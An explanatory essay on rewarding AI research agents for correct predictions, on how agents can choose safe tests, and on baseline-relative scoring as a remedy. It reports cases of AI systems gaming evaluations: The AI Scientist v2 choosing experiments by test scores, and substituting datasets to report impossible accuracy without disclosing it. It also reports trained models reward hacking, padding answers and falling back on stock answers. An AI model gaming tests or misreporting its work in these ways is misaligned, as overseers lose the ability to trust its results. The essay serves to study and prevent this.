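# Who chooses the test when an AI agent's explanations are scored by their predictions

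## Explanations, predictions and the right to choose the test

An AI research agent is a system, usually a large language model with tools, that does scientific work with some independence. It reads papers, writes and runs code, designs experiments and reports on them. Much of what it reports is explanation, a stated account of why a result occurs, from which further results should follow. Human scientists often report explanations too. Xie, Long and colleagues (2026), in *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, sampled recent papers from high-impact natural-science journals and found that 70.2% offered a mechanism as an explanatory result.

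People who train research agents want to reward good explanations, and one way is to reward the agent when the predictions that follow from its explanations come true. Someone then has to choose which predictions to test. If the agent chooses, it can earn the reward with predictions that would have come true even if its explanations were wrong.

### Why pay for predictions at all

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) names two natural sources for the numerical score that training needs: a benchmark whose answers a program can verify, or a language model that judges the agent's work. Explanations are hard to score either way. A program has no answer key to match them against because, as Xie and colleagues point out, two statements of the same mechanism can use quite different words. A judge that goes by plausibility is easy to satisfy. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial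 Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same American health-survey data. They told one to find evidence that higher vitamin D is associated with less depression, and the other to find no such link. Using analytic choices that an epidemiologist could defend, the first agent reported a small association (p = 0.0006) and the second reported none (p = 0.855). Someone who read only one of the reports would have had little reason to object.

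An explanation's consequences are easier to check than the explanation itself. A consequence is a result that should appear, if the explanation is true, in conditions that nobody has looked at yet. It becomes a prediction when someone states it before seeing the outcome, usually with a probability.

*Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an agent's explanation improves predictions. The researchers asked a language model to forecast the outcome of a planned experiment, once with the explanation and once without it, and credited the explanation with any improvement. Across 336 cases in machine learning and molecular prediction, they could not confirm that the agents' explanations improved the forecasts. A mechanism that the researchers wrote themselves as a control did reduce the average error, by 2.60 percentage points. The method can therefore detect a useful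 explanation, so the agents' result is probably not due only to an insensitive test.

Prediction is also only part of what people want from an explanation. *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) set agents 26 open research problems and scored both how well their mechanisms predicted new measurements and how many scientific insights could be derived from them. The mechanisms found by OpenAI's GPT 6 Astra nearly matched those found by human scientists on prediction, scoring 47.4% against 48.8%, but scored only 29.4% against 69.7% on insight. Other language models judged the insight questions, so the insight scores are less reliable than the prediction scores, but the gap is large. Even a flawless reward for correct predictions could therefore leave some of an explanation's value unrewarded.

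### A model that flatters its users

As a running example, suppose an agent studies why a language model flatters users. The agent proposes that the model does this because it tracks the opinion stated in the prompt. The obvious rival explanation is that the model seeks the user's approval.

The example uses "flatters" broadly, to mean that the model agrees with the user, or reassures the user, more than the question warrants. The research literature uses the term sycophancy. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found that agreeing with a user's false claim and praising the user correspond to separate directions in a model's internal activity, and that they could turn either behaviour up or down with little effect on the other.

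Eight consequences of the explanation, with a short name for each:

| Name | Consequence | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Echo | Whenever the model agrees with a user's stated opinion, the prompt contains an opinion | Trivial |
| Any change | Adding opinions to a thousand questions alters at least one answer | Trivial |
| Wrong opinion | Accuracy falls when the user states a wrong answer | Already known |
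| Expertise | A self-described professor sways the model about as much as a self-described beginner | Already known |
| Hidden answer | The model agrees just as often when the user will never see its answer | Risky |
| Removed heads | Disabling the components that carry the opinion ends most of the agreement and spares accuracy on plain questions | Risky |
| Pushback | "Are you sure?", which names no answer, leaves a correct answer standing | Risky |
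| Advice | A user who asks for advice and states no opinion gets no more reassurance than a person would give | Risky |

A safe prediction is one that is very likely to come true whether or not the explanation is right. Echo and Any change are safe because they are trivial, following from definitions or from what everybody knows about language models. Wrong opinion and Expertise are safe because anyone can look them up. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) told seven small open models that the user believed a wrong answer, and the models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average. Claims of expertise hardly changed that rate. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) found the same pattern across 14 models and about 42,000 questions. Every model did worst when the user's opinion was wrong, and changing the user's claimed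 expertise moved accuracy by at most 0.02.

The four risky consequences could easily have failed, and two of them did. Researchers have tested all four, though on different models.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) told four frontier models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false belief swayed the models' answers about equally in both conditions.

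In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the components that move information from one place in a text to another, in three small open models. They found a limited set of heads that carries the stated opinion. Disabling those heads removed most of the sycophantic agreement and reduced accuracy only slightly.

The prediction failed for pushback. Chen and colleagues found that when the user merely asks "Are you sure?", which gives the model no stated opinion to track, a different set of heads suppresses the correct answer and promotes a new one. The prediction also failed for advice, at least on older models. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked eight of these models personal questions in which users mostly leave their beliefs implicit. The models offered emotional validation in 76%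 of cases, compared with 22% for human respondents.

The example assumes that the agent has not seen these four results. If it had, its predictions would be already known, however daring they looked, so whether a prediction is "risky" depends on what the proposer knows as well as on the consequence itself. It also depends on wording. If the agent narrows "flatters" to mean only agreeing with a stated opinion, the prediction about advice, which could have refuted the explanation, becomes trivial because it is true by definition.

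### Five jobs, often done by one agent

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes machines that form hypotheses, deduce their consequences, design and run experiments, and interpret the results. His robot Adam, which studied yeast genes in the 2000s, already chose experiments that would distinguish between its competing hypotheses. The field aims to combine all these tasks in one machine, but it helps to consider them separately when deciding how to reward an agent.

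Scoring an explanation by its predictions involves five roles: proposing the explanation, deriving its consequences (as in the table above), choosing which consequences to test, running the test, and scoring the prediction against the outcome. We call the agent that proposes the explanation the proposer. For Hidden answer, running the test means writing the two sets of instructions and collecting the replies.

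These jobs are easy to combine. In *SciGame* (2026), a set of discovery games for AI agents, a single agent called the Player states its hypotheses, gives numerical predictions under each of them, and proposes the next experiment. Xie and colleagues split the work, so that their agent only proposes the explanation. A separate language model, the interpreter, reads only that explanation and gives probabilities for whether a quantity will rise, fall or stay the same in a given comparison. They use a separate model because the proposer, if asked, might answer from data or half-finished analyses missing from the explanation. The benchmark's builders chose the comparisons, and a program does the scoring.

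The subject here is the third job, selection, and whoever does it is the selector. King remarks that nature is honest, meaning that the physical world does not try to deceive the scientist who experiments on it. This is reassuring about how a test runs, but it does not protect against a selector who chooses only tests with convenient answers.

### Hit rate, Brier score, logarithmic score

The crudest score is the hit rate, the share of predictions that came true. An agent that offered all eight consequences above as predictions would have been right on six, a hit rate of 75%. The hit rate ignores confidence, so an agent that is 51% sure of a prediction gets the same score as one that is 99% sure of it.

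Scoring probabilities works better. Suppose the agent gives both Hidden answer and Pushback a probability of 0.8, and only Hidden answer comes true.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the prediction came true and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Hidden answer scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and Pushback scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, for an average of 0.34. This agent therefore did worse than a forecaster who says 0.5 every time, who would score 0.25. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, which gives double the modern figure for a yes-or-no question.

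The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. With natural logarithms, Hidden answer scores ln 0.8 = −0.22. Pushback scores ln 0.2 = −1.61, because the agent gave a probability of only 0.2 to the outcome that occurred. The average is −0.92. Higher is better under this rule. The two rules differ most when a forecaster declares something certain and is wrong. The penalty is then 1 under Brier's rule and infinite under the logarithmic rule.

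Both scores are proper, which means that a forecaster does best, on her own expectations, by reporting the probability she really believes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, write S(P, Q) for the score that a forecaster with belief Q expects from announcing P. A rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, and strictly proper if only the honest report reaches the maximum. (They treat scores as rewards. Most recent work treats them as losses, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes, and the inequality flips.)

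A small calculation shows why anyone bothers. Suppose the agent believes that Pushback has a 0.7 chance of coming true, and announces r. Its expected Brier penalty is

0.7 × (1 − r)² + 0.3 × r²

which comes to 0.21 for an honest r = 0.7, 0.25 for r = 0.5 and 0.30 for r = 1. Honesty is cheapest. Now drop the squares and charge the plain distance between probability and outcome. The honest report has an expected cost of 0.42, and a false claim of certainty only 0.30. That rule pays people to exaggerate.

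Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe, but the rule doesn't determine which questions they are asked. Gneiting and Raftery warn that two forecasters' scores are directly comparable only if both faced exactly the same set of situations, since otherwise the better score may reflect easier situations rather than more skill. With research agents, the dispute is over which situations to include.

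### Goodhart's law and severe tests

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A high rate of correct predictions is decent evidence of a good explanation as long as nobody chose the predictions to raise that rate.

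Before this problem had a name, Brier complained that some of his fellow forecasters were "playing the system" and found it easier to work out how a forecast would affect their score than to work out the weather. His score stopped them from gaining by misreporting their probabilities. It didn't have to deal with the choice of questions, because weather forecasters can't skip the difficult days. Training a model on a score puts much more pressure on that score than human forecasters do. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that early attempts to train a forecaster by reinforcement alone consistently led to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the intended task.

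Philosophers of science have treated the same difficulty as a question about evidence. Karl Popper held that a claim earns scientific standing by being put through tests that could refute it. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, made this idea more precise. In her account, a claim has passed a severe test if the result agrees with the claim, and if the test would very probably have produced a result that agreed less well had the claim been false.

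Wrong opinion is a poor test by this standard, because accuracy would also fall if the model sought approval and tracked opinions only as a means to it. Hidden answer is a much better test, because an approval-seeking model should behave differently when the user won't see its answer. Making this test severe still takes some care, because a model that ignored the sentence about who would read its answer would also pass. Shapira and colleagues therefore checked separately that their models understood the instruction and used it when it mattered.

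It can be hard to tell from the outside whether an agent has tested itself severely. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes an agent that recorded its hypotheses, with a probability for each before and after testing. The paper allows two readings of how the hypotheses the agent favoured from the start fared. The agent may have given high probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them, or it may never have tested those hypotheses hard enough to overturn them.

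### Four answers

The agent itself could choose the test, provided that it scores higher for predictions that could easily have failed. Alternatively, a human or machine reviewer could choose after the agent has committed to its explanation and predictions. A third option is to have an adversarial model look for the test most likely to break the explanation, much as Fa and Culjak want agents to focus on finding ways a claim can fail. Finally, the tests could be drawn from a pool of experiments and outcomes hidden from the agent, so that nobody chooses them. Xie and colleagues similarly score their agents on comparisons that the agents never see.

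## Why an agent rewarded for its own predictions offers safe ones

All four answers are attempts to deal with the same incentive. It affects even an agent that never misstates a probability, because it comes from the choice of questions.

### The price of a question

Suppose the agent believes that a prediction has probability p of coming true, and announces p. If the prediction comes true, the Brier penalty is (1 − p)². If it fails, the penalty is p². The expected penalty is therefore

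p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

The Brier score is proper, so a forecaster minimizes its expected penalty by announcing the true probability p. The expected penalty is then p(1 − p), which is 0.21 at p = 0.7 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99. An agent that switches from questions it can predict with 70% probability to questions it can predict with 99% probability therefore cuts its expected penalty by 95%, without having to learn anything about language models.

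The logarithmic score gives the same ordering. With its sign reversed, so that lower is better, the honest forecaster's expected penalty is

−[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

which information theorists call the entropy of the question.

| Belief p | Expected Brier penalty | Expected logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.325 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.056 |
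| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 0.008 |

The logarithmic rule penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, so moving from questions the agent can answer with 70% confidence to ones it can answer with 99% confidence cuts the expected penalty about elevenfold, compared with twenty-one-fold under the other rule. Both formulas give the same value for p and 1 − p, so a confident denial has the same expected penalty as an equally confident assertion. For example, the agent could score very well by giving a probability of 0.001 to the model answering flattering questions in Latin.

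Switching to another proper rule doesn't remove the problem. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021), following Gneiting and Raftery, notes that any strictly convex function yields a strictly proper rule, and that the function gives the honest forecaster's expected reward at each belief. Over beliefs from 0 to 1, such a function is always highest at one end or both. If the rule also treats "yes" and "no" alike, the function is lowest at 0.5 and rises steadily towards 0 and 1, so the forecaster expects the least reward on a question it considers a coin flip and the most on one it is certain about.

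This shape rewards forecasters for gathering information. A weather forecaster who has seen the satellite pictures should expect a better score than one who hasn't, because the pictures move her probabilities towards 0 or 1. Proper scoring rules all reward honest reporting, but they differ in how strongly they encourage an expert to do the work of gathering information, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) compares them on this. The score still depends only on the announced probability and the outcome, so an agent that becomes certain after a month of experiments scores the same as one that was certain from the question alone.

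A proper scoring rule therefore keeps the agent honest about each question and still leaves it better off with the easy ones.

People on public forecasting sites can skip any question, and Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, worked out which ones they should skip to improve their scores. A forecaster whose average Brier score is p(1 − p) should skip every question whose probability lies between p and 1 − p, even if she knows that probability exactly. With an average of 0.09, for example, she should skip everything between 10% and 90%. If she announces 60% and the event happens, she still adds a penalty of 0.16, which is worse than her average. Sempere and Lawsen object that this rewards skill at finding easy questions, which nobody who needs answers to hard ones should want.

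A research agent can improve a bad record in the same way. The agent in the earlier calculation averaged 0.34 on Hidden answer and Pushback. If it adds eight safe predictions at 0.99 and all of them come true, its average falls to 0.07. A calibration check, which tests whether things the agent calls 99% likely happen about 99% of the time, would reveal little wrong, because safe predictions are easy to calibrate.

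The agent's best strategy depends on how the scores are added up. If it earns points for each prediction, such as 1 minus the Brier penalty, it scores best by making as many safe predictions as it can think of. If it only accumulates penalties, it scores best by predicting nothing. Requiring a fixed number of predictions per explanation prevents both strategies, but the agent can still fill the quota with near-certainties unless the score also compares each prediction with a baseline.

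### Safe, trivial and already known

Predictions of this sort are empty, meaning their success gives little reason to believe the explanation. Echo and Any change are easy to dismiss because they are obviously trivial, but other empty predictions are harder to dismiss.

Suppose a company released a new model last week, and the agent predicts that the model's accuracy will fall when the user states a wrong answer. The prediction is new because nobody has measured this, and it isn't true by definition, since a model could in principle ignore what users think. But it is still safe, because Seo and colleagues found the same pattern in all 14 models they tested, and the rival explanation, that models seek approval, leads to the same prediction.

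Or suppose the agent predicts that disabling a few randomly chosen attention heads will leave most of the flattery in place. A careful scientist would run this experiment as a control for Removed heads, to check whether the drop in agreement came from general damage to the model. But the prediction isn't worth rewarding, because it follows from almost any account of flattery.

A wide margin can make a risky prediction safe without changing its subject. The prediction in Hidden answer is that the model agrees "just as often" when the user won't see its reply. This could easily fail if "just as often" means within two percentage points, but could hardly fail if it means within forty. In training, generous margins can lead a model to give safe answers. *PhysEvolve* (2026) trained a model on physics questions with partial credit for near misses. On questions about a hidden physical parameter,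 the average reward reached 0.787 while fewer than 7% of answers were exactly right, because the model had fallen back on stock answers, such as the middle value on the list of options.

It is hardest to detect that an agent already knew the outcome of a prediction when it measured that outcome privately. The agent could run all four risky tests on fifty questions each, see that Pushback and Advice fail, and then "predict" only Hidden answer and Removed heads, at 0.95 each. A reader would see two bold predictions and two successes. A literature search can reveal that an outcome was already published, but a private trial run shows up only in the records of the agent's work. An agent may also know an outcome without realizing it. A language model that read about Expertise during training could give the right answer with high confidence and be unable to name the source.

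Safe predictions still have some use as checks. If a model were no less accurate when users told it wrong answers, that would be strong evidence against the explanation that it tracks stated opinions. But rewarding an agent when such predictions succeed is a problem, because their success was nearly guaranteed.

### People who test their own methods and drugs

Scientists who introduce a new method usually compare it with older ones, and they choose the data, the measure of performance and the settings. In *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021) measured how much this matters for methods that clean up the raw data from one kind of chip. The chip detects methylation, a chemical modification of DNA, at about 450,000 places in the genome. Dozens of these methods exist, and papers that introduce one compare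 it with its predecessors. Later papers often repeat the comparison between two methods, either as an independent benchmark or as part of introducing a third. The later researchers have no obvious stake in which of the earlier two performs better.

Buchka and colleagues identified 27 relevant studies, with 19 pairs of methods that were compared both in the paper introducing the newer method and in at least one later, neutral paper. The new method beat the old one in 18 of the 19 comparisons by its own authors (94.7%). It won 49.5 of the 77 neutral comparisons of the same pairs (64.3%), counting a tie as half a win. Since the pairs are the same, the gap can't be due to new methods being better than old ones. New methods do seem somewhat better, because 64.3% is well above the 50% that equally good methods would achieve, but the researchers who introduced them apparently exaggerated the improvement.

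Many papers contain several comparisons, on different data or by different measures. The gap is smaller when each comparison is counted separately. New methods won 83.2% of 164 comparisons by their own authors and 61.2% of 667 neutral ones. So authors report some defeats, even in papers that favour their method overall.

The study is meant as an illustration and has clear weaknesses. Buchka and colleagues didn't search the literature systematically, and the person who extracted the results knew which papers were neutral. The team recorded only which method won, not by how much, and could not calculate confidence intervals because comparisons within a paper depend on each other. The gap also has several causes besides the choice of test. Authors know their own method better and tune it more carefully. They may develop several variants and report whichever did best. They look for a bug when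 their own method does badly but may accept a rival's bad result without checking, and an honest scientist could do this for years without noticing.

Drug companies have a similar choice when they pay for a trial, because they can pick the competing drug and its dose. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) collected company-funded trials comparing newer antipsychotic drugs. They masked the drug names and doses in 30 abstracts and asked two physicians which drug each abstract favoured. The physicians named the sponsor's drug in 27. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on which company had paid.

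The doses may be part of the reason. The maker of risperidone ran trials at 2 to 6 mg a day, while its competitors consistently tested risperidone at higher doses. Some trials allowed up to 12 mg, even though research from the mid-1990s had found more side effects and no more benefit above about 8 mg. Several trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg, which excluded its most effective dose of 20 mg. Heres and colleagues say they have no proof that these choices changed any result.

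Studies of other drugs have found similar patterns. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* (Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues, 2007) covers 192 trials of cholesterol-lowering statins. Among the 95 with industry funding, the odds of a result favouring the drug under test were about 20 times higher if its maker had funded the trial, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 93. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* covers 157 trials in leading medical journals between 2018 and 2020. Industry-funded trials more often had positive results and more often compared the drug with a placebo or with nothing. A placebo is usually easier to beat than the best existing treatment, but there can be innocent reasons for using one, since regulators often want that comparison too.

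None of these three studies can separate the choice of comparator from everything else a sponsor controls. In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, Oostrom (2024) separated them by comparing trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against the same competitors under different sponsors. She found that companies do choose weaker competitors for their drugs, but that even against the same competitor, a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker had sponsored the trial. The antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Effexor's maker alone funded, and in one of the three with other funding.

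Most of that remaining effect seems to come from which trials get published. Trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to be published, and the effect shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. She found no sign that sponsors favoured their drugs through the design features she could observe, such as dosage, trial length or the patients enrolled. The sponsorship effect was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance.

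Oostrom's result suggests that policing only the design of tests is not enough. A sponsor can run fair trials and still get a flattering record by publishing only the ones it wins. A research agent does the same when it runs trials privately and submits only the successes as predictions.

### Two AI scientists choose their benchmarks

An AI agent has no career or share price to protect, so it might choose its tests more neutrally. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined this in two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both can carry a machine-learning project from the first idea to a finished paper.

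The researchers invented a task so that neither system could have seen it in training. The task is to sort strings of coloured shapes into "accept" and "reject" according to a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles". They built 20 benchmark datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them meaningless five-letter names, and shuffled the list for every run. Before running any experiments, each system had to choose four datasets for evaluating its method. The only clue to difficulty was a made-up "best previous score" for each dataset, which was higher for easier datasets.

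Agent Laboratory made an explicit choice in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it took the first four datasets on the list, whatever they were. When the researchers removed the previous scores, it still took the first four 79.6% of the time. The AI Scientist v2 chose the easiest of five difficulty levels 47.1% of the time when it could see the previous scores. Without them, it spread its choices almost evenly over the five levels, with 18.0% going to the easiest.

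That is poorly described as cherry-picking, even though it looks like it. A high previous score means that the dataset is easy, but also that the record is hard to beat, so a system trying to beat earlier methods would have some reason to choose other datasets. Luo and colleagues list among their main findings that the systems avoided benchmarks on which their own methods happened to perform well. This is some evidence against the idea that AI scientists already bias tests in their own favour, but it is limited because the systems chose before running any experiments and so had no results of their own to cherry-pick from.

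In a second experiment, the internal scoring step that each system uses to decide which of several experiments to pursue or report had access to the test results. The researchers took five candidate experiments from each of 20 projects, chosen so that the candidates ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. (Validation data are for comparing methods during development. Test data are for one final evaluation, and using them to choose between methods inflates the final score.) The researchers then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score, and changed nothing else. A scoring step that ignored the test data would have made the same choices as before.

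| System and candidate chosen | Original scores | Test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory, worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2, best in training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2, worst in training and validation | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Each percentage comes from 200 trials. Both systems followed the test scores to some extent, and The AI Scientist v2 largely followed them. In nearly half the trials, it chose an experiment that had the worst record by every other measure. This is much closer to the behaviour that matters here, because a selector that sees outcomes before choosing will tend to choose the flattering ones.

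The systems sometimes changed the test itself. To look for cheating, Luo and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test data, which put a ceiling of about 80% or 70% on the accuracy that any method could honestly reach. The AI Scientist v2 reported 97% or more in four of its 20 runs. It had not trained on the test data. It had made up its own datasets or used only part of the ones it was given, and the finished papers sometimes failed to mention this. (Kasirzadeh, in *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, a short talk about the study, told the audience that the systems do peek at test data, but the paper reports no such finding.)

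Such choices are hard to detect afterwards. The researchers asked a separate language model to spot four sorts of flaw, including poorly chosen benchmarks and selection after the fact. It was right 51% of the time when it read only the finished paper, no better than guessing, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

All of this concerns two systems that worked on machine learning with models that are now well out of date. More importantly, both systems run on ready-made language models guided by prompts and code, and nobody had trained them on a reward that depended on which benchmarks they chose. Their behaviour shows habits, such as taking whatever comes first and favouring high numbers, that a better model might well drop. Training on such a reward would give an agent a reason to choose easy tests even if it were not careless.

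### What training adds

Group relative policy optimisation is a common way to train a language model with reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at the same task, a program scores them, and training makes the attempts that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at explaining flattery. Two happen to offer predictions it is 99% sure of, six offer predictions it is 70% sure of, and its confidence is well calibrated. The expected Brier penalty is 0.0099 for each safe attempt and 0.21 for each risky one, so the group's average is 0.16. The safe attempts do better than the average by 0.15, and the risky ones do worse by 0.05. Luck will affect the scores on a single task, but over thousands of tasks the safe attempts will score better on average. Training therefore makes them more common for as long as any risky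 attempts remain to compare them with.

The agent can learn to offer safe predictions without intending to deceive anyone, or even having a concept of a safe prediction. If it started out with a scientist's habit of trying to prove itself wrong, training would gradually remove that habit, because attempts that showed it would score below average. Some designers of self-play training plan for this. In *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), a model writes problems for itself to solve, and it earns no reward for writing a problem on which all the attempted answers agree, because that problem was too easy.

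*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) provides direct evidence that training pushes research agents towards safe choices. Researchers trained a model to propose ideas for improving a small language model. A program implemented and ran each idea, and the reward depended on how well the result performed, with zero for ideas whose code failed. Over 68 rounds of training, the average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246, but the best idea in each round showed no clear improvement.

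The model learned to keep proposing versions of two simple and reliable changes: swapping one standard component for another, and averaging the network's saved versions over time. These made up 51 of the 128 ideas in a round at the start and 119 of 128 by the end. The model's reasoning also became shorter, probably because longer reasoning went with more complicated ideas, which failed to run more often. The researchers briefly tried several remedies, including a penalty for similar ideas, and saw no clear gain. The model was rewarded for performance, not for correct predictions, but like an agent scored on its own predictions, it chose what to test and received a higher reward when the test went well.

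Models trained to state facts accurately can play safe in two other ways, one of which is to say less. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded long answers only if a judge could verify every claim in them, with a small penalty for thin answers. On a benchmark of factual questions, one model went from 16.6 claims per answer to 5.2, and the share of correct claims rose from 28.7% to 52.2%. The number of correct claims per answer therefore fell from about 4.8 to 2.7. The result depended on the details of training, though. When the model also summarised its reasoning for the judge to check, it still made 8.0 claims per answer and 75.7% were correct, which is about 6.1 correct claims, more than the original 4.8.

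The other way to make a safe prediction is to change the subject. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes an early experiment in which the model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details about his work weren't readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The model was rewarded for these facts, which are the nearest thing in these experiments to a trivial prediction because they would have been true whoever Leon Wildes was.

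The team then varied the reward to see what caused this. When they rewarded only the share of claims that were true, that share rose from 45.0% to 69.7%, but a judge preferred the new answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. Adding a reward for the number of true claims raised accuracy to 74.5% but lowered the preference rate to 36.9%, as the model padded its answers with general statements that had little to do with the question. Rewarding relevance helped. For this, a language model compared each answer with one from the original model. Accuracy was then 68.1%, nearly as high as with the accuracy reward alone, and the judge preferred the new answers 54.4% of the time.

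## Letting the agent choose and paying it for risk

One remedy is to let the agent keep choosing the test, but to give it a lot of credit for correct predictions that nobody else would have made and none for predictions that everyone expected to come true.

### Why the agent should choose

The agent that proposed an explanation usually knows best what follows from it. For example, Removed heads is the prediction that disabling the components that carry the user's opinion ends most of the agreement. An agent that has looked inside the model can name those components. A reviewer who has read two paragraphs about opinion tracking is more likely to ask for Wrong opinion, an obvious test that is nearly useless. The agent also knows where its explanation differs most from what other people expect, and which tests could fail for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

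Popper and the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos expected theorists to make risky predictions themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts that Popper admired relativity because it made specific predictions that could have failed, but thought people could adjust Marx's theory of history or Freud's psychoanalysis to fit anything that happened. Lakatos judged research programmes by whether each new version of the theory predicted some unexpected fact, and whether such predictions came true.

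Another worry is that if someone else always picks the agent's experiments, training can't reward the agent for picking well. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) argues that science consists of answering given questions and coming up with good ones, and that developers of language-model agents have concentrated on the answers. It describes a curious agent as one that picks its next experiment by how much it expects to learn from the outcome.

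These arguments support letting the agent choose its tests only if it has a reason to pick bold ones, and Popper's definition of a risky prediction suggests how to give it one. He wrote that "Confirmations should count only if they are the result of risky predictions". By this he meant predictions where someone who didn't know the theory would have expected an outcome that contradicts the theory. That person's expectation is a baseline forecast made without the explanation, and it is easy to put into a formula.

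### Scoring the improvement on a baseline

Suppose a forecaster who hasn't seen the explanation gives a prediction the probability b, and the agent announces p. Score both with the logarithmic rule and pay the agent the difference. If the prediction comes true, the agent earns ln p − ln b, or ln(p/b). If it fails, the agent earns ln((1 − p)/(1 − b)), which is a loss whenever p is higher than b. An agent that believes p therefore expects to earn

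p ln(p/b) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − b))

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from b, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when p and b are equal and positive otherwise.

Suppose the agent gives Hidden answer a probability of 0.7. A forecaster who believes that models seek approval gives it only 0.2, because such a model should stop flattering when the user won't see the reply. The agent's expected gain is

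0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) = 0.877 − 0.294 = 0.58 nats

Now take Echo, which is true almost by definition. The agent gives it 0.99, and so does everyone else, so the gain is zero whatever happens. (The baselines here are invented for illustration.)

| Prediction | Agent's p | Baseline b | If it comes true | If it fails | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echo | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
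| Wrong opinion | 0.99 | 0.97 | +0.02 | −1.10 | 0.01 |
| Hidden answer, baseline undecided | 0.7 | 0.5 | +0.34 | −0.51 | 0.08 |
| Hidden answer, baseline sceptical | 0.7 | 0.2 | +1.25 | −0.98 | 0.58 |

The agent's order of preference has reversed. Under the plain logarithmic score, a question the agent could answer with 99% confidence was the better choice, but such a question now adds nothing to its score unless other people have missed something about it.

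The rule is still proper, because the baseline's score doesn't depend on what the agent announces, so subtracting it can't change which announcement is best. If the agent privately agrees with the sceptical forecaster that Hidden answer has a 0.2 chance but bluffs by announcing 0.7, it should expect to lose 0.53 nats.

The scoring also removes the incentive for two other bad strategies. Padding a record with safe predictions adds nothing to the total and lowers the average. Making no prediction scores zero, so the agent has a reason to make one whenever it can predict better than the baseline.

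The same subtraction works with the Brier score, where the expected gain is (p − b)², or 0.25 for Hidden answer with the sceptical baseline. The gain on any single prediction is at most 1 with the Brier score but has no upper limit with the logarithmic score, which matters once agents look for predictions with tiny baselines.

### Choosing claims that other models doubt

Some evidence suggests that a language model can pick out risky claims that are true. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, used public tables that record how well thousands of small neural networks perform. A typical claim is that a certain change to a network helps less when a certain connection is missing. The tables settle every such claim, so no new experiments are needed.

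The baseline came from a panel of other language models. Each rated every possible claim without looking at the tables, and the researchers adjusted the ratings to match how often each type of claim was true. A claim scored T − π, where T is 1 if it was true and 0 if it was false, and π is the panel's adjusted probability. Under this rule, the agent only decides which claims to make and doesn't state a probability. Its expected score for each claim is p − π, where p is its own probability that the claim is true.

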